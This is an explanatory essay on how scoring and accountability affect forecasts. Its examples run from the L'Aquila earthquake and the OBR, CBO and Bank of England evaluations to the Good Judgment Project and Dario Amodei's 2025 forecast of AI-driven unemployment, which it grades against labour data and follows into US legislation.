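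Many companies that went public by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company created to buy a private one, published revenue projections several years ahead. They relied on the safe harbor, which they thought covered a merger but not an ordinary public offering. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor et al., 2022) found that only about 35% met or beat their projections. These were often young companies with little revenue, so their revenue would have been hard to forecast under any rule. The SEC removed the protection in 2024.

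These studies suggest that the forecast's horizon matters more than the safe harbor. Someone who gives quarterly guidance for six years makes 24 forecasts of the same kind, and each can be checked against the company's accounts within months. That is roughly enough to distinguish skill from luck, though the quarters aren't fully independent. Analysts' forecasts of the same figure provide a benchmark. An executive who predicts human-level AI in five years makes only one forecast, which is very hard to check because there is no agreed measure, and may have left the company before it falls due. Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken (2005), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that managers' guidance was more biased where investors had more trouble detecting bias.

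Investors may not want to punish a failed technology forecast. The million robotaxis Elon Musk predicted had not appeared by the end of 2020, but Tesla's shares had risen more than tenfold since his prediction, largely for other reasons. Shareholders who had believed him and kept their shares had made large gains, so they had little reason to complain.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

Officials don't face a drop in share price when a forecast is wrong, and in the United States it is very hard to sue them personally for a mistaken forecast made on the job. Italy went much further after an earthquake on April 6, 2009, killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a laboratory technician had alarmed residents with predictions based on radon gas. The government's civil protection department responded by convening a commission of experts in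 the city on March 31.

Around the time of that meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television interviewer that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were discharging energy. When the interviewer asked if people should relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. The experts were more careful at the meeting, where, according to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule one out. They didn't publicly correct De Bernardinis, and some families who would normally have slept outdoors after a strong tremor stayed inside on the night of the earthquake.

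In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. The judge faulted them for assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information, and he linked these failures to 29 of the deaths. Many news reports wrongly said the seven were convicted for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeals court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

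The final result separates a forecast that failed from a reassurance that had no scientific basis. It was fair to call a large earthquake unlikely. An international commission led by the seismologist Thomas Jordan reported in 2011 that a series of tremors can multiply the chance of a large earthquake by a hundred or more, yet usually leave it below 1% on any given day. A forecaster who said 1% on March 31 would score very badly for April 6 but could still have been perfectly calibrated. De Bernardinis's claim about discharging energy was wrong when he made it, because small tremors make a large one more likely, not less.

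Courts took more than three years after the first verdict to draw that distinction, and by then the threat of prison may have changed how other experts behaved. The head of the national risk commission resigned the day after the convictions, saying that its members could not work under such conditions. In January 2013, after a moderate earthquake in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, officials advised people to spend a night outdoors. Thousands did, and no large earthquake came. One false alarm is weak evidence of a change in behavior, and the advice may have been sensible, but Tetlock and Mellers would expect analysts who fear punishment for a missed threat to raise more alarms than equally skilled analysts who do not.

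Jordan's commission instead recommended that governments publish earthquake probabilities routinely, even in quiet periods, and keep the scientists who estimate the risk separate from the officials who decide what to do about it. Then De Bernardinis could still have told people to stay at home, but residents could have compared his advice with the scientists' estimate.

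## Do governments forecast better when their forecasts are checked?

Many governments already handle economic forecasts roughly as Jordan's commission wanted them to handle earthquake risks. An independent office or a central bank publishes the forecasts on a fixed schedule and later compares them with what happened. A few intelligence agencies have also scored their analysts' forecasts.

Supporters of these checks tend to treat three separate claims as one: that forecasts became more accurate, that officials used them, and that decisions improved. Most of the good evidence is about accuracy.

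### Watchdogs that publish their own errors

In 2010 the British government moved official forecasting of the economy and the public finances from the Treasury to a new body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. An early edition of its *Forecast evaluation report* argued that having to justify a forecast in detail "forces you only to make judgements you are willing to defend".

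The latest assessment, the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), covers the financial year 2024–25, when the government borrowed £152 billion.

| Forecast made in | Borrowing forecast | Spending | Receipts | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | £116 billion | £216 billion too low | £180 billion too low | £36 billion too low |
| March 2023 | £85 billion | £101 billion too low | £35 billion too low | £66 billion too low |
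| March 2024 | £87 billion | £64 billion too low | About right | £65 billion too low |

The oldest forecast came closest on borrowing only because inflation pushed up both spending and receipts, so its large errors on each nearly cancelled out. The July 2020 figures come from a scenario rather than an official forecast. The OBR chose to evaluate that scenario in place of its March 2020 forecast, which it had made before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. That choice was reasonable, and the OBR published the March 2020 comparison in separate tables, but it meant the forecaster picked which forecast to discuss.

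The OBR also has to assume that the government will do what it has announced. In autumn 2024 a new government raised departmental spending, so part of the £65 billion gap came from a change of policy. To separate policy changes from other causes, the OBR sorts its errors into later policy changes, economic surprises, changes in accounting categories and a remainder, which covers faults in its own models and judgement.

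The OBR's biggest economic surprise was inflation. In March 2023 it expected prices to rise by 0.6% in 2024–25, but they rose by 2.4%, mainly because the 2022 energy price shock fed into wages more than the OBR had expected. It has since changed its assumption about how much energy prices affect other prices. The new rise in energy prices in 2026 will test that change.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, runs a similar check and adjusts its old projections for laws that Congress passed later. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the agency's June 2024 projections for that year put revenues 6% too low and the deficit too high by 0.7% of GDP. Excluding customs duties, the deficit error was 0.3% of GDP. Which figure is the fairer measure depends on whether a forecaster should have foreseen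 President Trump's tariffs, and the CBO sensibly published both. Each is smaller than the average error of 1.1% of GDP that the CBO gives for comparable past projections, though one good year is weak evidence that its forecasting has improved.

The White House doesn't have to use the CBO's forecasts. CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, reported in *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* that the CBO's 2025 forecasts were close to those of the Federal Reserve and most outside economists, while the president's budget office expected growth of about 3% a year for several years. The CBO's well-documented rival forecast evidently didn't lead the administration to lower its own.

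### Does independence remove optimism?

Jeffrey Frankel (2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments were too optimistic about their budgets, by about 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, Frankel and Jesse Schreger (2013) found that eurozone governments already over the deficit limit of 3% of GDP were especially likely to forecast a rapid improvement that didn't come. A likely motive is that these forecasts let them put off tax rises and spending cuts. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution supplied the budget forecasts.

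Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019) found a similar result in *Independent fiscal councils*. In a panel of European Union countries, having a fiscal council (an independent body that assesses the public finances) was associated with more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and better compliance with budget rules.

Neither study was an experiment, and countries choose whether to have a council. A government that creates one may already have decided to be more honest, so its forecasts might have improved anyway. Governments also often create councils after a crisis, when the previous forecasts look terrible, so forecasts for the next few years will tend to look better whoever makes them. Councils also do different jobs. Only the Belgian and Dutch bodies share the OBR's task of producing official budget forecasts, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for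 Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by British members of parliament. Many of the others publish alternative forecasts that a finance minister can ignore.

Researchers can address the timing problem by subtracting the errors that private forecasters made in the same years. Suppose a ministry used to overestimate growth by 1.0 percentage points when private economists overestimated it by 0.6. After an independent office takes over, both the office and the private economists overestimate growth by 0.7 points. The official error has fallen by only 0.3 points, but the part that politics might explain has fallen from 0.4 to zero. This wouldn't prove that independence caused the change, but it would rule out the explanation that the later years were easier to forecast.

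Since 2010, the UK's independent Office for Budget Responsibility has overestimated annual growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points when forecasting five years ahead, and other forecasters have made similar errors, Schomberg reported for Reuters in 2025. Independence therefore doesn't seem to remove whatever optimism economists share.

Comparisons between the OBR's forecasts and the Treasury's earlier ones depend heavily on the period. Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, said in evidence published in the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025) that the OBR has tended to be more accurate and less biased than the Treasury was, leaving out the pandemic. But the journalist Conway, writing in *OBR* during the organisation's early years, found the OBR's growth forecasts considerably worse than the Treasury's had been over the previous two decades.

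Publishing errors has not corrected them quickly either. University of Oxford economists argue in *Improving forecasting accuracy at the OBR* that the office has made large systematic errors since 2010, and that a method which corrects itself after an unexpected shift would have predicted productivity better. Growth has kept coming in below forecast despite fifteen annual reviews. The reviews do seem to have some effect eventually. An economist at JP Morgan told Schomberg that the OBR's evaluation report had foreshadowed its large downgrade in 2017, and in November 2025, a few months after admitting the 0.7-point error, the OBR cut its forecast for productivity growth again.

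### Better forecasts and budget decisions

British finance ministers can't ignore the OBR's forecasts, because the Budget is based on them. The Dutch government has more freedom. Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch forecasting bureau, told a House of Commons committee that her government uses the bureau's figures for growth and unemployment but makes its own budget forecast. She thinks unbiased forecasts are a better basis for policy because people "tend to be rosy, normally".

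It is much less clear that Britain's budget decisions improved. Tom Josephs of the OBR told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that successive governments had planned for borrowing to fall, but it had stayed at around 5% of GDP since the pandemic. Lord Turnbull, a member of the committee, doubted that ministers who get very good information will make sustainable decisions.

Davies (2026) argues in *headroom on the headroom* that fiscal policy has been worse since 2010 partly because of the Office for Budget Responsibility. The government's main budget rule depends on a forecast several years ahead, so each new forecast leaves the minister with either spare money or a shortfall. Running costs are hard to cut at short notice, so the government adjusts investment instead, and stopping and starting projects is wasteful.

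The amounts make this plausible. In March 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had a margin of just under £10 billion for meeting her fiscal rules. The JP Morgan economist estimated that lowering expected growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year would cost £9–18 billion. A forecaster who has typically been wrong by 0.7 points can't say with any confidence whether a government with that margin will meet its rules.

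The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) puts the blame on politicians. It rejects calls to change the OBR's position fundamentally and warns policymakers against blaming the forecaster when money is tight. The committee has a point, since the chancellor chose both the fiscal rule and the thin margin for meeting it. But Davies's objection still holds, because an honest forecast can lead to bad decisions if a rule depends on it being far more precise than it is.

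Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, a Resolution Foundation paper, argue that independent fiscal institutions reduce what governments pay to borrow, a possible benefit that neither side's argument covers. This would be a gain even if the forecasts were no more accurate, because lenders may accept lower interest rates in return for openness. However, the argument applies estimates from elsewhere to Britain, and nobody can observe what Britain would have paid to borrow since 2010 without an OBR.

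Forecasters rarely face personal consequences for their errors. Richard Hughes resigned as the OBR's chair in December 2025 because outsiders had got early access to one of its reports, not because of a forecasting error.

### The Bank of England after Bernanke

British inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecast. After widespread criticism, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found "significant shortcomings", Pylas reports for the Associated Press in *Ex-Fed chair Ben Bernanke finds ‘significant shortcomings’*. The forecasting technology was out of date, and Bernanke wanted the Bank to drop its "fan chart", which shows bands of probability around a central path, and discuss alternative scenarios instead. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE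 to shift to scenario analysis* reports that the Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's forecasts with those from several statistical models and a survey of outside forecasters. To make the comparison fair, Bank staff gave the models only the data available at the time. None of the alternatives would have beaten the Bank over the past decade. Staff also estimated what the Bank would have forecast in 2021 had it known later energy prices, and found that those prices account for about half of the miss at the peak. Other global shocks explain most of the rest.

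The Bank's forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low after 2022, and it has predicted too much unemployment since 2015. These errors are harder to excuse, because a regular review should catch errors that keep going in the same direction. Staff have already changed how the Bank's models handle energy and the speed at which interest rates affect the economy, but it is too early to know whether this has improved the forecasts.

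Some of the other changes make the Bank harder to hold to account. Its published forecast used to be the "best collective judgement" of the committee that sets interest rates, but it is now a staff proposal that most members accept as a reasonable baseline, so no member is really responsible for its errors. Graders also cannot score a scenario published without a probability, whereas they can check whether inflation falls within the fan chart's 90% range about nine times in ten. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) lists the end of the fan chart among the main topics of discussion.

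Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, argues in the evaluation that the public should judge the committee by whether it sets good policy to meet the 2% inflation target, since forecasts are only a means to that end. This argument is convenient for an institution whose forecasts were badly wrong, but it is right about decisions. A committee can still respond well once it sees that its forecast was wrong, and even a perfect forecast of 11% inflation would not have helped if the committee had failed to act on it.

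### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies seldom let outsiders score their forecasts. One exception was in Canada, where David Mandel and Alan Barnes assessed 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). Barnes had managed the analysts, whose division covered the Middle East and Africa, and had encouraged them to attach numbers to their judgements.

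The analysts were very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and senior analysts were better than junior ones. They were also well calibrated. When their probabilities were off, they were underconfident, so the events they called likely happened even more often than they had forecast. Tetlock's academic experts had mostly been overconfident. The Canadian analysts also rarely hedged with probabilities between 40% and 60%. Mandel and Barnes removed most of the underconfidence by statistically adjusting the forecasts to be more extreme.

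Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. They may have been protecting themselves where an error would bring the most blame, though Mandel and Barnes's data can't show their motives.

The study shows that working analysts can make accurate forecasts that outsiders can score. It had no comparable group of analysts who worked without numbers, so it doesn't show that keeping score made the analysts accurate. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and some of those forecasts were easy.

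### The tournament behind the Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) paid for the American tournaments from 2011. It gave five research programmes the same questions, on matters such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and who would still be in power in Zimbabwe. Each programme recruited its own forecasters and could combine their answers however it liked. IARPA judged the combined forecasts by their Brier scores over the whole time a question was open, which rewarded a programme for being right early.

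The Good Judgment Project won the forecasting tournament, and its best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report that these methods beat the other programmes by 40% and a simple average of the project's own untrained forecasters working alone by 60%. The project randomly assigned people to different conditions, so it could estimate how much some of its methods contributed.

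| Method | Approximate gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | 10% | Forecasters in the other programmes |
| Training against common biases | 10% | No training |
| Working in teams or prediction markets | 10% | Working alone |
| Statistical methods of combining forecasts | 35% | A simple average |

The estimates for training and for teams are the most convincing because forecasters were assigned to them at random. *Developing expert political judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that a training module lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each of four years. The effect of recruitment is harder to judge because the programmes also differed in other ways. In the second year, the project's superforecasters, working in five teams of twelve, beat the target IARPA had set for the fourth year.

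The largest gain came from arithmetic and didn't require anyone to forecast better. Part of it came from "extremizing", which means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. Tetlock (2015), in *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class I*, gives the example of a president whose advisers all say 75%. If they have all seen the same evidence, the answer is 75%. But if one has satellite pictures, another has intercepted messages and another has a spy, each is missing what the others know, and the right answer is higher.

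Suppose four advisers start from even odds, and each has independent evidence that favours an event by 3 to 1. Their combined evidence favours it by 3⁴, or 81 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%. Real evidence overlaps, so the algorithm makes a smaller correction by raising the odds to a power that the statisticians estimate from past questions. With a power of 2, odds of 3 to 1 (75%) become 9 to 1 (90%).

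IARPA's tournament scored the untrained forecasters who worked alone as well as the elite teams. It therefore measured what training, teamwork and better statistics add once people know they are being scored. It didn't directly test whether scoring itself improves forecasts, although these results are often cited as proof that it does. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that scoring also made the forecasters more careful, because they showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters do. That is suggestive, but people who volunteer to answer hundreds of questions about foreign politics may already have been unusually careful.

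### The agencies' own market

A popular claim is that the project's amateurs beat the professionals. In *Superforecasting*, a summary of a talk by Tetlock, Brand (2015) wrote that superforecasters did 30% better than intelligence officers with access to classified information. This figure seems to come from a comparison with prices on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where staff traded on a classified network. Because it compares two ways of combining forecasts, it is little evidence of how well a typical analyst forecasts, and even less of how accurate the written reports that presidents read are.

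Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) found that the market's prices were more accurate than the probabilities analysts inferred from reading intelligence reports. Mandel replied in 2019 that it was "too soon to tell" whether the market or the reports were better. The comparison has a clear weakness, because a reader who has to guess what "may" means will introduce errors that the report's author didn't make. But policymakers have to make the same guess, so the test was arguably a fair measure of what they get from the reports.

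The market ran from 2010 to 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security officials about why it never became part of normal work. Their 2023 paper, *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis*, points to organisational obstacles more than to inaccuracy. A market price also comes without an explanation, and an official who reads "35%" will want to know why it is 35% and what would change it. Companies have also abandoned internal prediction markets that were accurate.

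Newer programmes have tried to get closer to policymakers. In Britain, the Cabinet Office started an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it, or about eight each. In the United States, the University of Maryland launched a public forecasting site called INFER in 2022 to inform government analysts, and the RAND Corporation later took it over. Counts of users and forecasts measure only participation, and there appears to be no public study showing that a minister read a forecast or did anything differently because of it.

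### Did probabilities reach the people in charge?

In 2014 Tetlock and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman went to Washington to persuade intelligence leaders to score explicit probabilities. In 2015 Tetlock said that much of the intelligence world still considered the idea radical.

Even a president who is given numerical estimates may not use them. When Barack Obama asked in 2011 how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, his advisers' estimates ranged from about 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%. Obama said it sounded like a coin flip. Tetlock suspects that if friends had given him the same range of estimates for a basketball game, he would have put the odds at three to one. If the advisers relied on partly different evidence, the combined probability should have been higher than 75%.

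Obama was willing to order the raid at a 50% chance that bin Laden was in the compound, so he would also have ordered it at 75% or 90%. Bin Laden was there, but a more accurate probability would not have changed the decision. Better forecasts improve decisions only when they change what an official chooses, and studies that average Brier scores over hundreds of questions don't record how often that happens.

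In San Francisco on November 23, 2015, someone asked Tetlock whether the intelligence agencies would adopt the lessons of the tournament. Pressed for a number, he gave a 70% chance that in ten years national intelligence estimates, the agencies' most formal joint assessments, would contain "ten times more numerical probability estimates" than in 2005, according to Brand.

The deadline for Tetlock's forecast passed in November 2025, but there isn't enough public evidence to grade it. Most of the estimates are classified, and nobody seems to have published a count for either year. The agencies' 2015 directive gives percentage ranges for words such as "likely", but analysts can still use the words without the percentages. The 2021 estimate on climate change, one of the few published since, expresses its judgements mostly in words. That is some evidence against Tetlock's forecast, though one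 public estimate may not be typical of the classified ones.

The forecast's wording would make it hard to grade even for someone with access to all the estimates. If the 2005 estimates contained no numerical probabilities, ten times as many is still none, so the forecast came true whatever happened. If they contained two, it needed twenty. A grader would also have to decide whether to count a standard table of percentage ranges at the front of a document. Tetlock gave a probability and a date, which is more than most people do when asked for a forecast without warning, but a registry should list the forecast as "unresolved". If an official with clearance ever does the count, Tetlock's Brier score will be 0.09 or 0.49.

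### Rewarding results or methods

An experiment within the Good Judgment Project came closer to testing accountability than the tournament as a whole did. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups for ten months. One group was accountable for its accuracy, one for using good methods, one for both, and a control group for neither.

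The accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Those accountable for outcomes did better than those accountable for their methods, and the gap widened over the months. This counts against the older view among psychologists that judging people on results makes their thinking worse. The findings probably differ because many laboratory studies last an hour, while these forecasters saw question after question resolve and could learn from the results.

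People held accountable for their process wrote explanations that were more useful to others, and observers who read them made better forecasts. The group held accountable for both process and outcomes was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group. An agency whose analysts mainly write for one another might accept slightly less accurate individual forecasts in return for better explanations.

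The result conflicts with the dissertation that found little benefit from accountability on highly random or politically charged tasks, unless the tournament's questions were less random than those tasks. Chang and colleagues think they were, and call the setting "moderately noisy". Most questions also resolved within months, and the participants were volunteers who didn't have to please a ministry or risk losing a job over their forecasts. A treasury official forecasting growth five years ahead would wait five years for one result, while a tournament forecaster answering monthly questions would get about sixty. The official might also have moved to another post by then.

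## Do these tools help institutions respond to AI?

Like that treasury official, legislators preparing for AI may have to decide years before anyone can tell whether a forecast was right. Amodei's warning about office jobs is a useful test because it included numbers and a time window, politicians repeated it, and the government publishes unemployment figures every month.

### What Amodei said about jobs

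The American news site Axios interviewed Amodei for *Behind the Curtain*, published on May 28, 2025. The article reports him saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". This is the journalists' paraphrase, so "could" may be their word. In the closest direct quotation, Amodei imagines a world where AI has cured cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

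The forecast window, counted from publication, runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Amodei gave no probability. "Entry-level white-collar jobs" isn't a category in official statistics, so a grader would have to define it. The unemployment forecast is easier to check, but the grader should still require evidence that AI was the cause. American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and another shock like that would match Amodei's number without supporting his forecast.

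Other people soon changed the forecast's wording. After Amodei repeated it in January 2026, Fortune (2026) summarised it as saying that the jobs "will be eliminated", not that they could be. In *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), Senator Josh Hawley presented the unemployment figure as something "experts project" over "the next five years". *Newsweek* reprinted Hawley's sentence in December 2026 without its date, so a reader would think the deadline was the end of 2031. A registry should judge the original forecast against a deadline of May 2030 and list the January 2026 version separately.

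### The labour market so far

Unemployment was 4.2% when Amodei spoke and 4.0% in November 2026. The November figure makes the job market look healthier than it was, because the rate fell when people stopped looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, but even if all those people counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6%, since the labour force is about 170 million.

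Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Raising unemployment from 4% to 10% would take about 10 million more unemployed people, roughly 70 times the number of cuts blamed on AI in 2026. Employers' explanations are also unreliable. In the year after New York began asking companies to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, none said it had. Some companies may hide AI's role, while others may blame it for cuts they would have made anyway.

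Comparing occupations avoids relying on what employers say. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic compared workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI with workers in jobs where it saw almost no AI use. Unemployment in the exposed group had not risen measurably faster since late 2022. The method could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. By Anthropic's calculation, laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs would raise national unemployment from 4% to 13%, so the method should easily detect an increase on the scale of Amodei's forecast.

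There is more evidence for the other part of the forecast. Anthropic found that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though the result was barely significant. It also cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 6–16% fall in employment among workers of that age in exposed occupations, which is still far from half. Young people who can't find a first job may go back to school or stop looking, and then they don't count as unemployed.

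In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his forecast that AI would not make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now". That forecast can be checked in July 2027, so he and Amodei could both be right. McCrory's forecast also needs criteria, because he didn't say how large a rise would be noticeable.

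*Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas, 2026) reports that by October 2026 some experts were saying AI's effect on jobs had turned out far better than forecast. But someone who began with a 50% chance of 10% unemployment within the 48-month window, equally likely to arrive in any month, should lower that estimate only to 47% after six months without it. The lack of extra unemployment in jobs exposed to AI is stronger evidence, at least against a gradual rise. It is weaker evidence against a sudden rise, and the Axios journalists expected employers to switch "almost overnight".

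The only fair grade for the forecast for now is "open". AI's abilities have advanced quickly since the interview, so the calm figures may mostly reflect how slowly employers adopt it. Anthropic estimated in March that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics jobs, while actual use of its own model covered 33%. The forecast window also has 42 months left, which is enough time for a large rise in unemployment. In the recession that began in late 2007, unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in 22 months.

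### From forecast to legislation

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, and more have followed. The bill with the clearest link to Amodei's forecast, from Hawley and Senator Mark Warner, would have major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Hawley justified it with the 10–20% figure. He named no source, but the figure matches Amodei's.

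Another bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes a July Senate hearing on the bill, where the witnesses mostly played down the risk of mass unemployment. One of them, Ken Clark, said it was not "the greatest long-term workforce risk". Clark's claim has no date or probability either, so it is at least as hard to grade as Amodei's.

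Later bills would spend money. In August Representative Greg Casar introduced one that his office described as protection against mass unemployment caused by AI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). In September Senator Mark Kelly proposed that the AI industry pay for job training and a stronger safety net. A supporter quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) said he had watched internet policy arrive "years after the consequences did". In October Senator Ron Wyden proposed up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefits, up from the usual maximum of 26, whenever unemployment reaches 8.5%. Wyden's party is in the minority, and Blake (2026) writes in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the bill is unlikely to pass.

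None of these federal bills appears to have become law. Giella reports that two states have gone further. Connecticut's disclosure rule took effect in October 2026, and California's takes effect in July 2027. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Amodei. New York introduced its disclosure question in March 2025, before his interview, and Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* lists others who have warned of mass unemployment, including Hinton and Senator Bernie Sanders. It also notes that established forecasters such as Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund expect only a small rise in unemployment.

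Legislators have mostly responded to this disagreement by asking for data, which is sensible because better statistics are useful whoever is right. But data alone won't prepare institutions for job losses. Many states' benefits systems took months to pay out emergency support during the pandemic. If Congress waits until 2030 to see whose forecast was right before fixing those systems, the fixes will come too late for people who lose their jobs in 2029.

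### Warnings that change the outcome

Amodei told Axios that "the first step is warn", so he partly meant his forecast to change what happens. If unemployment stays low until 2030, his supporters could say that people listened. A grader can test that defence by checking what people did in response and whether it could have kept unemployment down. Longer benefits help people who have lost their jobs, but they don't stop employers from replacing workers, and reporting rules do even less. Congress has passed nothing that would slow the replacement of workers, so the warning can't explain November's 4.0% unemployment rate.

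The defence would be stronger if some people had heeded a warning and others hadn't. Suppose an expert warns that attackers will shut down hospitals that don't fix a piece of software. Half the hospitals fix it and stay open, while attackers shut down several of the others. The warning was clearly sound, even though most hospitals were fine. If the hospitals that didn't fix the software all stay open too, the warning probably exaggerated the danger. Such comparisons are harder for forecasts about jobs because workers and companies can move between states, but a grader could still compare similar companies that adopted AI at different speeds.

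A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) says chief executives were listening to predictions like Amodei's, and that companies which cut staff too early might have to backtrack, as some already had. Before managers at Axios could fill a job, they had to explain why AI wouldn't soon be doing it. An employer that stops hiring juniors for this reason makes part of the forecast come true before the software can do the work. If it starts hiring again two years later, the loss was temporary, so a grader should use an average over a year or more instead of the worst month.

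Amodei also sells a product that employers might use to replace staff. That gives him some influence over whether his forecast comes true and a commercial reason to describe the product as powerful. However, he proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, which he said was not in his economic interest. A grader can't separate these motives but can still check the unemployment rate.

### When a 5% warning is worth acting on

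Suppose economists tell a state that there is a 5% chance that unemployment will reach 10% in the next five years. Repairing the state's benefits computers would cost $20 million. If unemployment did reach 10%, late and mistaken payments would cause $600 million of damage with the old computers and $100 million with repaired ones.

The repair would save $500 million if unemployment surged. With a 5% chance of a surge, the expected saving is $25 million, so the state should pay $20 million for the repair even though it will probably never need the new system. Over 100 unrelated risks with the same odds and costs, the state would spend $2 billion and avoid about $2.5 billion of damage, although about 95 of the warnings would look like false alarms. A forecaster who put each risk at 1% would have advised against every repair, because the expected saving would have been only $5 million each time.

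The break-even point in this example is 4%, so it matters whether the true chance is 5% or 3%. Outcomes can't settle that in time, because a grader would need about 475 independent forecasts to tell 5% from 3%, by the same two-standard-error rule that requires 84 to tell 70% from 60%. For rare events, legislators have to look at the forecaster's reasoning and at how often similar warnings came true. For example, Anthropic's study mentions that researchers once identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, and that a decade later most of those jobs were still growing in number.

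Missing a disaster usually does more harm than a false alarm, but people can misuse that argument to justify almost any alarm. The harm from a false alarm depends on what people do about it. Repairing a computer system does little harm if the danger never comes. Persuading students to avoid a profession can do a lot. Hinton's advice about radiology would have done so if more people had followed it, because hospitals turned out to need more radiologists. Axios suggested that readers in vulnerable jobs reconsider their careers. A 5% chance of computer failure could easily justify repairs, but the same chance of mass unemployment might not justify that advice.

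### Does scoring silence people?

A chief executive who expects critics to grade every forecast may stop forecasting, or say only what "could" happen. The Italian politicians who faced fact-checks said somewhat less afterward. Losing such forecasts would be a loss because people inside AI companies often see new abilities before legislators do.

Executives were already keeping quiet without anyone scoring their forecasts. Axios reported that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same concern about jobs as Amodei, and that chief executives were afraid to discuss it. Amodei spoke publicly and has since been criticized both for being wrong and, in Senator Moreno's letter, for causing panic. The executives who said nothing publicly have no forecasts to grade. A fair registry would at least credit people for making a testable claim, whatever the outcome.

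Probabilities, short-term indicators and stated conditions would also make honest warnings less risky. Amodei gave none of the following numbers, but he could have said something like this:

- There is a 20% chance that American unemployment will reach 10% by May 2030, if no law slows companies' use of AI.
- There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2027 unemployment in the most exposed quarter of jobs will have risen at least one percentage point more than in the least exposed.

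If neither event happened, these forecasts would get Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.09, so warning people would do little harm to his record. The second forecast would also give legislators some evidence more than two years before the first came due. If Congress slowed the use of AI, the first forecast would be void and would not be scored as wrong.

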